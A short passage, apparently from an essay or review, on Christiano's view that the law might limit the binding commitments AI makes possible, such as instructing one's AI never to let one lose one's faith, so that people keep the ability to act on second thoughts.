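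These safeguards are useful only if people can still act on second thoughts. Christiano therefore favours restricting some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible. For example, the law might forbid someone from instructing her AI never to let her lose her faith. Somebody with sound values would have to enforce the rule and decide which commitments to allow, because few people would want to keep open the option of bringing back slavery.
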